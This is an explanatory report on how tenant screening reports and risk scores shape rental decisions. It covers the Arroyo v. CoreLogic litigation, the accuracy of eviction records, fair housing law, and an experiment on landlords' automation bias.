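# Human Review of Automated Rental Decisions: What Makes It Meaningful, and the Evidence on Automation Bias in Leasing

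## How rental applicants are screened and where a person enters the decision

Tenant screening is the background check that a landlord runs on a rental applicant before offering a lease. In the United States, most landlords buy the check from outside companies, which search credit files and court records and sell the results as a tenant screening report. Many of these companies also sell a risk score, a number or label computed from the records, or a recommendation such as accept, decline or accept with conditions. A person at the landlord's office usually makes the final decision, at least formally. Legal definitions of meaningful human review vary, but the term usually means that this person reviews the application with the evidence, training, time and authority needed to reach a different result.

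Little is publicly known about the tenant screening industry. The United States has no federal register of screening companies, and an informal estimate from 2006 put their number as high as 650. The fullest description is *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Its staff drew on lawsuits, academic research, conversations with people in the industry, and the public materials of 17 companies. The report is therefore good evidence of what the companies sell, but weaker evidence of how leasing offices use it.

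### One application, from form to notice

Before anyone applies, the housing provider, meaning the owner or management company responsible for the decision, chooses the screening criteria. Some screening companies let the provider set "knock-out" rules, such as an income below three times the rent, an open bankruptcy, an unpaid eviction judgment or a match to certain crimes. This is the earliest point at which a person can intervene, and it affects the most applications. A regional manager who tells the software to reject everyone with an eviction record, whatever the outcome of the case, has adopted a blanket screening policy and in effect decided many applications without seeing them. Some software allows finer distinctions. RealPage, a large property software company, lets landlords vary the treatment of a criminal offense by its type, severity and age. But the few property managers who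 spoke to the CFPB had made little effort to check their criteria against how tenants later turned out. One had too few units for the analysis, and another regularly reviewed its criteria only for legal compliance.

The applicant rarely knows much about how she will be screened. She fills in a form and pays a fee, typically $40 to $59, which usually covers the cost of the screening report. She often does not know the criteria, and she may not know which company will run the check, so she has no practical way to inspect her record beforehand.

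The screening company then assembles the file, mostly by automated lookup. Credit data come from one or more of the three nationwide credit bureaus. Criminal and eviction records come from more than 13,000 courts, often through data brokers who copy them in bulk and update the copies only occasionally. Court records often lack some identifying details, so the company has to work out which ones belong to the applicant. Some companies deliberately search with only part of a name, such as a first initial and surname. This "wildcard" matching can return other people's records.

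The company may send back a recommendation based on knock-out rules, which apply the provider's own criteria to the matched records. It may also send a risk score from its proprietary model, which estimates the chance of an outcome such as an eviction or missed rent. The CFPB knew of no company that had published its model's variables and weights in detail.

Leasing staff, the employees at the property who deal with applicants, receive the result, and this is the second point at which a person can intervene. How much they can do depends on the information they receive. One sample report from On-Site, a screening company that RealPage owns, contained a recommendation to reject, a score with a short explanation, and the criteria behind the result, but not the court records. An employee with only that page can follow the recommendation or ask somebody else, but she can't check it herself. At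 least one vendor, SafeRent, has sold this limit on staff judgment as a benefit, advertising its models as "eliminating reliance on judgment calls by the leasing staff." Small independent landlords appear to want more discretion than that, while corporate landlords, whose management software typically has screening built in, may rely more heavily on the reports. Surveys and interviews are needed to find out how often either group follows a recommendation.

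If the provider turns the applicant down wholly or partly because of the report, federal law requires an adverse action notice. Landlords can give this notice after the decision, whereas employers must warn a job applicant before they act on a background report. According to tenants and some researchers, many landlords give no notice or give it only orally. An applicant who learns the reason can ask for reconsideration, a second decision on the same application, which gives a person at the provider a last chance to intervene. By then the apartment may have gone to someone else, particularly if the applicant must first dispute the record with the screening company.

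### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Following nine recommendations out of ten does not by itself show that a leasing agent has this bias. If the records are right and the score predicts what the provider cares about, following it is sensible, and an agent who kept second-guessing it would probably make more mistakes.

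Each half of that definition describes one kind of error. Suppose a report lists an eviction filing, which opens a court case that may end in dismissal or settlement, and the software recommends declining the applicant. The applicant has attached the court's order dismissing the case, and the provider's criteria exclude dismissed cases. An agent who declines anyway makes a commission error because she follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in the file. Now suppose the software recommends accepting another applicant and raises no flag, although his pay stubs name two different employers for the same job. An agent who misses the discrepancy because nothing prompted her to look makes an omission error, which harms the provider.

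The example depends on the provider's criteria. If the criteria exclude anyone with a filing, even a dismissed one, the agent who declines has applied a bad rule correctly, and whoever wrote the rule is the person to persuade. The example also depends on the dismissal order being in the file. An agent who sees only the word "decline" cannot make a commission error, because she has no information that contradicts it. Training might help an agent who ignores a dismissal order, but it won't help one who never received the order.

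For the same reason, a high rate of agreement between staff and software is hard to interpret. The informative decisions are those staff make when other evidence in the file contradicts the recommendation. An override, a human decision that departs from the recommendation, does not prove that a review was careful either. An agent can override the software to let in a friend or to keep out a family she dislikes.

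### How accurate the records are

How much to rely on a screening report depends on how often such reports are right, and nobody has a good figure for that. In 2022 the CFPB found no definitive analysis of how often screening companies attach the wrong person's record to an applicant. It also found no independently validated, publicly available evidence that risk scores reliably predict how a tenancy will go.

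The number cited most in this debate, 22 percent, is the average share of eviction court records that either left it unclear how the case had ended or falsely represented the tenant's eviction history. It comes from *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021), which examined more than 3.6 million records from 12 states. *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020), a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, explains how the researchers sorted these records. "Unresolved" records had no outcome, "opaque" records had an outcome that a reader could not interpret, "duplicate" records repeated the same case, and "serial" records came from repeated filings against the same tenant at the same property.

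The CFPB points out that most of the records counted as false were real serial filings rather than clerical mistakes. A landlord who goes to court each time the rent is late leaves what looks like a string of evictions, even though the tenant may never have moved out. Large corporate landlords file at substantially higher rates than small ones, according to a 2016 Federal Reserve study that the CFPB cites, and may use filings routinely to collect rent. An applicant's record therefore depends partly on how readily her previous landlord filed.

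The share of ambiguous or false records also varied widely by state, from 7.4 percent in Connecticut to 46.6 percent in South Carolina, where serial cases alone made up 43 percent of the records. According to NLIHC, South Carolina's eviction rate dropped from 21.3 to 11.5 percent when the researchers corrected for these problems. Unclear outcomes cause a different kind of harm. A tenant may have won her case and still have a record that does not show it, as the researchers say in a passage quoted in Law360's *Eviction Case Data Often Inaccessible, Inconsistent*.

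None of this is an error rate for screening reports. Porton and colleagues studied the courts' records, and a screening company can make them worse, by matching them to the wrong person or using an old copy, or better, by checking them. (Their 3.6 million records are also not the 3.6 million eviction cases that landlords are estimated to file each year. The two numbers happen to coincide.)

Many screening companies probably do not have employees check court records. An automated lookup rarely costs a company more than a dollar, while manual verification costs around seven. Only five of the 17 companies in the CFPB's sample advertised any manual verification, and some of those may do it only after a dispute or at the landlord's request. Companies also have some reason to include doubtful records, because their customers are landlords, who may fear accepting a bad tenant more than losing a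 good one. In 2018, after a legal settlement, the three nationwide credit bureaus began requiring a match on name, address and either Social Security number or date of birth before adding a public record to a credit report. This rule effectively removed civil judgments from credit reports, but tenant screening companies did not adopt it.

Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans have fewer distinct surnames than white Americans do, so a search on names alone is more likely to match them to somebody else's record. In 2018 RealPage agreed to pay $3 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that its reports failed to meet accuracy requirements. The commission alleged, among other things, that some reports linked applicants to criminal records that were not theirs. Criminal records are also often incomplete, and on average states report the final outcome of the case for only 68 percent of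 the arrests in their databases.

More recent publications repeat these complaints without estimating how often the problems occur. Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E*, from the Princeton research group that produced the 22 percent figure, describes screening reports that include cases the renter won and that rely on partial name matches. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*, an advocacy paper, cites hundreds of federal lawsuits over records attached to the wrong person. The lawsuits are good evidence that these errors happen, but they can't show how common the errors are, since nobody knows how many applicants never found out.

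Even a correct record may predict little. TransUnion's score is meant to predict evictions, three or more late payments and insufficient funds, whereas RealPage validated its model on its own internal data against measures including payment defaults and balances owed at move-out. A landlord could not easily compare the two. Rent payment history, the most obviously relevant information, appears in the credit files of only about 2 percent of renters. The CFPB cites a study of four nonprofit housing providers in which 11 of 15 categories of criminal offense did not appear to predict a bad housing outcome. In that study, the effect of a misdemeanor became insignificant after two years and that of a felony after five.

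The scores may still be useful, and companies may hold good internal evidence for them. But an agent who has both a dismissal order and a score has no published evidence to justify trusting the score more.

### The two federal Acts

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs consumer reports, including tenant screening reports. It requires screening companies to investigate disputes and to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", but a company can meet that standard and still produce a wrong report. The Act limits how long most negative information may stay on a report, generally to seven years for arrests and civil suits. It lets convictions appear indefinitely, though several states set a time limit. It also requires landlords to provide the adverse action notice. None of these duties requires a landlord to have a person examine the report before acting on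 it.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of housing on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule has unequal effects. One such rule is a ban on applicants with eviction filings, since Black women are more likely than any other group to face eviction. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes the test the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted in 2013. The plaintiff must prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory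 practice would serve the same interest. A plaintiff challenging a blanket policy could propose individual review of each record as that alternative, which gives housing providers a legal reason to offer such review from the start.

The federal government is now withdrawing from disparate impact liability. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact rule, with comments due by February 13, as Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* reports. HUD argued that the statute does not spell out the tests and that the rules presumed discrimination from any difference in outcomes, as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026).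 As of early October 2026, no final HUD rule had been found.

Several other agencies have finished similar changes under other laws, which are easy to confuse. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended disparate impact as a basis for enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination*. In July the Education Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, as the Justice Department had already done (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites the Justice Department's rule in its discussion of tenant screening, but that rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act.

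HUD cannot repeal the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which held, five to four, that plaintiffs may bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but required a robust causal link between the policy and the disparity. HUD's proposal would leave courts to decide how such claims work. States can also act on their own. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance, welcomed by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, remain enforceable. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue over a blanket policy, but she has less reason to expect a federal agency to bring the case for her.

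## The Arroyo case: leasing staff who saw only that a record had been found

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in ArtSpace Windham, the Connecticut building where she lived, so her son Mikhail could join her. An accident the year before had left him with a brain injury and unable to walk or talk, and he was ready to leave his nursing home. WinnResidential, which managed the building and more than 120,000 units nationwide, turned him down because of a criminal record that its on-site manager could not see.

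The lawsuit that followed, against the company that supplied the screening software, led to a ten-day trial. Employees of both companies testified about how WinnResidential divided a screening decision between software, on-site staff and executives. Judge Vanessa Bryant of the US District Court for the District of Connecticut set out her findings in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). Her findings are rare direct evidence about employed leasing staff, but they concern one application at one company.

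### Fourteen months from denial to admission

On April 26 the on-site manager typed Mikhail Arroyo's details into CrimSAFE, a program from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions that searches criminal records. The results came back almost at once. His credit result was "Accept with Conditions", and his criminal history result was "Record(s) Found", followed by an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and to proceed with the property's screening policies. The manager told Carmen Arroyo that her son's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. The building's rules required staff to notify rejected applicants in writing, but she never received the adverse action letter.

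She called CoreLogic the next day and asked for her son's file. She was his conservator, meaning a court had appointed her to act for him. The first form she returned, in June, was incomplete, and her copy of the conservatorship certificate did not show the court's seal. In September a CoreLogic representative told her that she needed a power of attorney from her son, who lacked the legal capacity to grant one. CoreLogic dropped that demand in November and asked for a copy of the certificate with a visible seal, but the copy she sent the next day did not show one either. Judge Bryant had the impression that CoreLogic handed over the file only after the lawsuit began.

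Meanwhile Arroyo kept asking WinnResidential for an explanation. In November she moved into the two-bedroom apartment without her son and turned to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), WinnResidential told her in December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She sent the Pennsylvania court her son's medical history, and by April 2017 the charge had been withdrawn.

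In February 2017 she had also filed a complaint with Connecticut's human rights commission, asking WinnResidential to make an exception for her son because of his disability. The commission held a hearing on June 13, and ten days later WinnResidential admitted him. It later paid $50,000 to settle the complaint and agreed to train its staff in fair housing law.

In its answer to that complaint, WinnResidential wrote that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings". It said it had hired an outside company to do the checks and based its decisions on the results because it had "trust" in them. Yet the report included a request that staff verify the record, and WinnResidential's executives had the access to do so. Judge Bryant noted that the regional manager who signed the answer contradicted it at trial, where he testified that WinnResidential did have a way to get the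 details.

It is still unclear how far anyone at WinnResidential looked into the record. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023) says that nobody there opened the detailed record to reconsider the application, even after the regional manager took the matter to vice presidents, but neither court made that finding. If WinnResidential did tell Arroyo about the shoplifting charge in December, someone there had presumably learned what the record was.

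### What the provider chose and who could see it

CrimSAFE checks an applicant against a database of more than half a billion criminal records and reports only those that meet the housing provider's criteria. The provider sets these criteria in a grid, with 36 rows for categories of offense and four columns that separate felonies from lesser offenses and convictions from charges. In each box the provider enters a lookback period, the number of years such a record should count against an applicant. The maximum is 99 years for a conviction and seven for a charge. Mikhail Arroyo's shoplifting charge came up because WinnResidential had set the grid to include charges of that kind.

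CoreLogic made choices too, drawing up the categories and deciding which crimes went into each. Providers could not change them. In 2020, when Judge Bryant refused to decide the case without a trial, she pointed out that one category combined vandalism with certain traffic accidents, so a provider could not exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in those accidents. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023 in support of the Arroyos' appeal, draws attention to that ruling.

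Providers also decided who could see the records. By default, every new user could open the full report, with the case number, filing date, offense and disposition. To hide these details, the provider had to uncheck a box in the settings. WinnResidential had done this for its on-site staff. One of its executives testified that the company feared staff would let personal interests, such as leasing commissions, affect decisions that belonged to someone more senior. In a 2015 proposal to WinnResidential, which the Connecticut Fair Housing Center quoted on appeal, CoreLogic described the option of hiding full reports from on-site staff and noted that WinnResidential was already using it.

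Hiding records from on-site staff can be reasonable. Judge Bryant suggested that a provider might want to protect applicants' privacy, or to leave the assessment to people with special training. But both reasons assume that someone else reads the record before the applicant hears a decision. At ArtSpace the flag went to an employee who could not look behind it, and she announced a denial the same day. Executives could look up the details, and CoreLogic taught its customers how to receive a daily email about applicants with flagged records. Yet the judge described no step at which an executive had to look before the on-site manager spoke to the applicant. That missing step is the design fault. (Researchers have imitated this kind of report in an experiment on landlords.)

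The on-site manager had nothing to weigh against the flag, so this was not automation bias. But she could have passed the file up to someone with access to the record, and the instruction on the report arguably required it.

To reach a different result, a reviewer would have needed both access to the record and the authority to ask whether a pending charge for minor theft was a good reason to refuse Mikhail Arroyo, who could no longer walk. The charge was his and it matched WinnResidential's settings, so a reviewer who checked only those two things would have confirmed the denial.

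WinnResidential's management had a new reason to ask such questions. On April 4, 2016, HUD's lawyers issued guidance that a housing provider could not justify excluding people because of arrests that had not led to a conviction, and recommended assessing applicants individually. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers on April 15, and a WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. CoreLogic's account manager mentioned that other customers were setting up review boards. The on-site manager turned Mikhail Arroyo down on April 26.

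In 2018, WinnResidential's settings flagged 762 searches, or 2.2 percent of its applicants, but Judge Bryant's trial findings include no figure for how many of those people the company then accepted. The figure may exist, since CrimSAFE let staff record that they had accepted an applicant despite a match. Without it, nobody can tell whether executives regularly reviewed flagged applicants and missed this one, or whether a flag nearly always led to a denial.

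### The argument that CoreLogic caused the denial

Carmen Arroyo and the Center sued CoreLogic in 2018. Their main claim was that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The Act forbids discriminatory refusals to rent, as well as discrimination that would "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a dwelling. CoreLogic did not rent out housing, so the central question was whether its report had made the apartment unavailable.

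The plaintiffs argued that CoreLogic had in effect made the decision, whatever power the landlord kept. CrimSAFE passed some applicants through the criminal check automatically and flagged the rest, who were not admitted unless the landlord's staff intervened. Landlords paid more for CrimSAFE than for CrimCHECK, a CoreLogic product that only listed an applicant's records. CoreLogic promoted CrimSAFE as a way to free staff from interpreting records and to make decisions consistent. A landlord that reviewed every flagged file would lose much of the time it had paid to save, and frequent overrides would make its decisions less consistent.

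The wording of the result changed over the years from "Decline" to "Record(s) Found", but the plaintiffs said it still meant the same thing. They cited trial testimony that the newer phrase was "a soft way of saying" that the applicant had been declined. As late as August 2015, CoreLogic was telling customers that the program delivered an "accept/decline leasing decision" to their staff. After a delay, the software could also automatically email the applicant a denial (an adverse action letter) unless the provider canceled it. WinnResidential used this feature for a time, though not at ArtSpace.

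The US Department of Justice and HUD's lawyers based their argument on the text of the Act. The ban on refusing to rent already covers a landlord's own refusal, so "otherwise make unavailable" must refer mainly to other conduct, including conduct by companies that do not make the final decision. Courts had applied the phrase to home insurers on this reasoning, because a buyer without insurance cannot get a mortgage, and without a mortgage she usually can't buy the house. Lenders are free to drop their insurance requirement, but that had not protected the insurers. The government argued that a landlord's freedom to ignore a screening report should likewise not protect the company that wrote it.

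The government accepted that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant to causation, but denied that it settled the question. It wanted the case to go back to the trial court, which could examine how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's results, how other landlords used the program and how CoreLogic marketed it. This was the strongest part of its argument, because such evidence could have shown who made the decisions in practice, not just who had the authority to make them. The brief was weaker where it said CrimSAFE recommended that landlords "accept" or "decline" applicants. That description came from older forms, and Mikhail Arroyo's criminal history result contained neither word.

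### The courts' answer

Judge Bryant ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims in July 2023. She found that the housing provider decided which records mattered, who could see them, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant, and that no provider could reasonably believe CoreLogic made its housing decisions. WinnResidential's regional manager had testified that he believed this, but she did not find him credible, because he remembered little about the events and a more senior executive contradicted him. Her reasons for doubting his testimony are sound. Even so, a reasonable reading of the software does not show how staff actually understood it, and the manager's testimony was at least some evidence of that.

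CoreLogic (2024) defended the ruling in its appeal brief. It argued that CrimSAFE's main function was to remove records that a landlord considered irrelevant, which helped applicants get accepted. Data from one pool of applicants supports this, as CrimCHECK reported a criminal record for 14 percent of them and CrimSAFE for only 6 percent. However, the comparison does not show how many applicants landlords rejected under either product, and a landlord who receives a full list of records at least knows what they are.

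The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, decided the appeal on February 20, 2026. It agreed with the plaintiffs and the government on one important point, that Judge Bryant was wrong to begin by asking whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic at all, since the Act excludes no type of defendant. A screening company can violate it, as can banks, towns and real estate agents.

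But a plaintiff must also prove that the defendant proximately caused the harm. Under *Bank of America v. Miami*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision, this requires a direct relation between the conduct and the injury, not just foreseeable harm. Generally, the injury must happen at the first step after the conduct. In the Second Circuit's view, CoreLogic's conduct was to supply the program, and the denial was too many steps away because WinnResidential then chose the settings, decided who could see the records, and decided on the application.

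The court rejected several of Arroyo's objections. She argued that it should be enough that CrimSAFE made housing harder to obtain, but the judges replied that many things do that and the Act does not cover all of them. She argued that CoreLogic could have refused to report old records and charges without convictions, but federal law allows companies to report such charges for up to seven years. She also said that CoreLogic had chosen to send adverse results to staff who could not see the records. The judges answered that WinnResidential had made that choice, since full access was the default.

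In the same passage they noted that the leasing agent had not followed the instruction to verify the record. They mentioned that she lacked access to the full report, but did not discuss whether she could have followed the instruction without it. That question hardly matters for CoreLogic's liability, because WinnResidential had removed her access, but it is very important for anyone who treats such an instruction as proof that a review took place.

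Her fourth objection relied on *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about a hospital technician who served in the military reserve. Two supervisors who resented his service complained about him, and an executive then reviewed his file and fired him. The Court held that the hospital could be liable for the supervisors' bias even though someone else had made the decision. Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory. Arroyo argued by analogy that the landlord's final say did not cancel CoreLogic's part in the denial.

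The Second Circuit replied that the theory applies when the person deciding is a mere conduit for someone else's discrimination. This is narrower than a passage of *Staub* the judges had just quoted, under which a biased report can remain a cause even after an independent investigation. Their better reason was that the screening policies did not originate with CoreLogic, which had supplied accurate information according to criteria WinnResidential had chosen. This reason could also distinguish the insurance cases, because an insurer that refuses to cover a house normally applies its own criteria. The judges did not draw that distinction and cited the insurance cases only to show that the Act can reach companies other than landlords.

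On appeal, Carmen Arroyo also lost the only claim she had won at trial, which she had brought on her son's behalf over CoreLogic's demand for a power of attorney. The court reversed the award because she had never sent a valid copy of the certificate, even after learning what was wrong with it. However, the court accepted in a footnote that she could have had the shoplifting charge dismissed earlier if she had received the file sooner.

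### When nobody has to use the power to decide

The core of the ruling is sensible, because WinnResidential chose to count pending charges against applicants and could have stopped at any time. If CoreLogic had to answer for every customer's criteria, landlords might find it easier to blame the software for their own policies. Housing providers should conclude from the ruling that trusting the report will not protect them.

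The ruling gives screening companies good reason to keep telling customers to verify records, but little legal reason to find out whether they do. CoreLogic won largely because of its default settings, its training, the wording of its reports and the customer's power to accept anyone. All of these can be in place at a company where nobody ever opens a flagged record. CoreLogic was well placed to find out whether WinnResidential's staff verified records, because it met the company's executives every quarter to go over the screening statistics. The summary of one such meeting, in January 2019, included a suggestion that properties having trouble with a "criminal element" might increase their settings. That suggestion is in some tension with Judge Bryant's finding that CoreLogic had no significant input into the settings.

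Under the appeals court's reasoning, proof that WinnResidential never overrode a flag probably would not have changed the result, because the company would still have been following its own criteria. That proof would have mattered a great deal to a claim against WinnResidential, but no court has decided whether its criteria were lawful. The settlement came from a complaint about disability, and both courts in the CoreLogic case stopped at the question of causation, without weighing the plaintiffs' statistics on race or their proposal that CoreLogic attach the underlying records to every unfavorable report.

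Applicants will also find it harder to bring such cases. The Second Circuit held that the Center could not sue on its own behalf, because an organization does not suffer a legal injury merely by spending money to oppose a practice. The claim has to come from someone a landlord turned away. Arroyo learned what the record was only after about eight months, once the Center had become involved. An applicant without such help may never learn that a policy kept her out, let alone whether anyone reviewed her application.

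It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to other screening products. The Second Circuit treats proximate cause as a question of fact and overturns a trial judge's finding only if it is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake, so a different trial record could support a different result. The ruling also depends heavily on WinnResidential having set the criteria, which a landlord does not do when it buys a risk score from a proprietary model. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, now called SafeRent Solutions, was sued separately over its own score in *Louis v. SafeRent*.

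## An experiment on landlords: how a displayed risk score changed their decisions

WinnResidential's on-site manager knew that Mikhail Arroyo had a record but could not see what it was. In *Which Information Matters* (2022), Wonyoung So tested whether landlords decide differently when they can read the details of a record, or when they see a risk score computed from it. He recruited 209 self-identified landlords on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judged 25 simulated tenant screening reports, for a total of 5,225 decisions.

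### Three versions of a screening report

To make the reports realistic, So first collected 25 sample reports from 20 screening companies. Some were the companies' advertising, and public housing agencies had released others to The Markup, an investigative news outlet. Many were hard to interpret. One gave a dollar amount without making clear whether a landlord had claimed it or a judge had ordered it. Others presented arrest, charge and sentence as one event, although in New York, according to figures So cites, only 18.9 percent of felony arrests in 2019 led to a final conviction.

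He then built three formats from these samples. The flag-only format, modeled on CrimSAFE, showed the landlord only that an applicant had a criminal or eviction record. The scored format displayed a risk label of low, mid or high, and the landlord had to click a link to read the details. The detail-only format showed the full records without a score. Most of the samples resembled the detail-only format, but scores are probably more common in practice than the samples suggest, judging by So's later survey of California landlords for TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024).

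The labels followed a simple rule. An applicant with no record was low risk. An applicant was mid risk if they had an eviction case that was merely filed, dismissed or settled, a misdemeanor conviction, or a criminal case without a conviction. An eviction order, a felony conviction or a place on the sex offender register made an applicant high risk. In all three formats, So sorted the applicants by this rule, but only landlords with the scored format saw the labels.

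Every landlord judged five applicants without records, ten with mid-risk records and ten with high-risk ones, in shuffled order. In both risk groups, half the records were evictions and half were criminal. All the credit scores were "fair". The landlord could accept the applicant, refuse, or accept with a security deposit of up to three months' rent. Participants had to spend at least a minute on each report, and So blocked anyone who gave all 25 applicants the same answer. He had no way to verify that the participants were landlords.

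He also removed the applicants' names, so the experiment could not measure whether landlords treated Black and white applicants differently when their records were the same. His conclusion that these habits exclude people of color rests on other research showing that Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to have such records.

The article is inconsistent about which landlords saw which formats. So writes that he randomly assigned a format to each of the 25 reports, which would mean that a single landlord saw all three. But his table divides the 209 participants into groups of 65, 73 and 71, one for each format, which suggests that each landlord probably saw only one. The estimates that compare formats are also much less precise than those that compare records, as one would expect if the formats went to different people. This matters because a few unusually strict landlords in one group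 could make its format look harsher than it is. So's standard errors account for each person making many decisions, but the comparison still depends on about 70 people per format rather than thousands of independent choices.

### What the odds ratios mean in acceptances

So reports his main results as odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the chance of being accepted divided by the chance of being refused, so an acceptance rate of 75 percent corresponds to odds of 3. His model starts with odds of 11.037 for an applicant without a record in the flag-only format, and multiplies them by a ratio for each difference from that case. For a mid-risk applicant in the scored format, the ratios are 1.650 for the format, 0.258 for the record, and 0.346 for the combination of the two.

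11.037 × 1.650 × 0.258 × 0.346 ≈ 1.63

1.63 ÷ (1 + 1.63) ≈ 0.62, or 62 percent

The other acceptance rates below come from the same calculation. So's article does not list these percentages. The calculation uses the version of his model that leaves out the landlords' own characteristics, and adding those characteristics barely changed his estimates.

| Applicant's record | Flag only | Score, with detail behind a link | Detail without a score |
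|---|---|---|---|
| None (low risk) | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Mid risk | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| High risk | 73% | 39% | 60% |

The flag-only column is a useful check on the data. Landlords who saw this format could not tell a dismissed eviction case from an eviction order, or an arrest from a felony conviction, and they accepted mid-risk and high-risk applicants at almost the same rate.

Displaying the score was associated with an "additional 65.4% decrease in the odds of acceptance" for mid-risk applicants, according to So. Their acceptance rate was only 12 percentage points lower with the score than with the flag alone. The 65.4 percent is 1 minus 0.346, a ratio that compares two declines in the odds. With the flag alone, acceptance fell from 92 percent for applicants without a record to 74 percent for mid-risk applicants. With the score, it fell from 95 percent to 62 percent. The second decline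 is steeper by about 15 points, partly because it starts from a slightly higher rate. For high-risk applicants, the corresponding figure in the article is 85.8 percent, and acceptance was 34 points lower with the score than with the flag alone.

These acceptances include 2,110 decisions in which landlords asked for a deposit, nearly three in five of the acceptances implied by the model. Among these conditional acceptances, So found that the deposit rose more steeply with risk when the score was displayed, by an additional 0.35 months' rent for mid-risk applicants and 0.4 for high-risk ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the average deposit for a mid-risk applicant, computed from his model, was 1.62 months' rent with the score and 1.41 with the flag alone, but 1.71 with detail and no score. Over a third of the additional rise also comes from lower deposits for applicants without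 records rather than higher deposits for those with them. As So acknowledges, some landlords set one deposit for everybody, and many states cap deposits below three months' rent.

### Eviction filings treated like evictions

In So's experiment, landlords showed little sign of worrying less about an applicant when they learned that a court had dismissed the eviction case or that the parties had settled it. They accepted about 74 percent of applicants with filings when the flag-only format showed only that there was an eviction record, and again about 74 percent when the detail-only format showed how the case had ended, if it had. Legal scholars often complain that screening reports emphasize eviction filings and omit the context, as Gold (2025) does in *Asymmetrical Tenancies*, but supplying the context did not help the applicants in this experiment.

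Landlords also made little distinction between eviction filings and eviction orders. When they saw details but no score, they accepted about 68 percent of applicants whom a court had ordered to pay or leave, compared with 74 percent of those with filings. They distinguished more between criminal records, accepting 67 percent of applicants with lesser records and 55 percent of those with serious ones. These rates are computed from So's separate models for eviction and criminal records.

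So concludes that landlords read filings as completed evictions. If they did, they were often wrong. He cites a count from Washington, DC, where only 5.5 percent of the evictions that landlords filed in 2018 were carried out. But his statistical test does not quite show that landlords saw no difference between filings and orders. It compares the gap between the two when landlords saw the detail with the gap in the flag-only format, where nobody could tell them apart and any gap was noise. A direct test would look only at landlords who saw the detail. A rough version of that test, based on the published standard errors and assuming each landlord saw one format, suggests that a gap as large as the one between 74 and 68 percent would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Landlords probably did hold an order against an applicant more than a filing, but the difference was small considering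 how much less a filing proves.

He also reports only one estimate for all the filings together, including cases with no recorded outcome, cases a judge had dismissed and cases the parties had settled. Landlords may have treated a dismissal more leniently than an open case, but a single estimate can't show that difference.

After the last report, each landlord had to explain in at least 50 words how they had decided. By So's count, 54 of them, or 49 percent, applied a blanket policy to eviction records, while 66, or 60 percent, said they had considered the details of criminal records. These percentages imply a base of about 110 people, roughly half the participants. A blanket policy usually means rejecting everyone with a record, but So also counts landlords who ignored the details and automatically added a deposit. This explains how blanket policies could be so common in an experiment where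 most applicants with records were accepted.

So considers two plausible explanations for how landlords treated filings. They may have misunderstood the records. The simulated reports could show an eviction order as "Civil judgment: $2,536" and a dismissed case as "Civil judgment: Dismissed without prejudice", and someone who has never been to housing court could easily take both for judgments against the tenant. Or the landlords may have understood the records and not cared how the cases ended, though only one participant clearly described this view, writing of eviction records that "it doesn't matter how long ago or how the case was disposed".

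The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If landlords misunderstood, a report that said in plain English "the court dismissed this case" might change their decisions, and So recommends that reports explain the difference between a filing and an eviction. He did not test such an explanation. If landlords understood and objected to any tenant who had been to court, better wording would achieve little, and the rule would have to change or the record would have to be kept from them. In a statement published in MIT DUSP's *How Tenant Screening Processes Influence Biased Rental Housing Exclusion*, he also calls for courts to seal eviction records when a case is filed. California and Nevada already did this when he wrote, and unsealed the record only if the landlord won.

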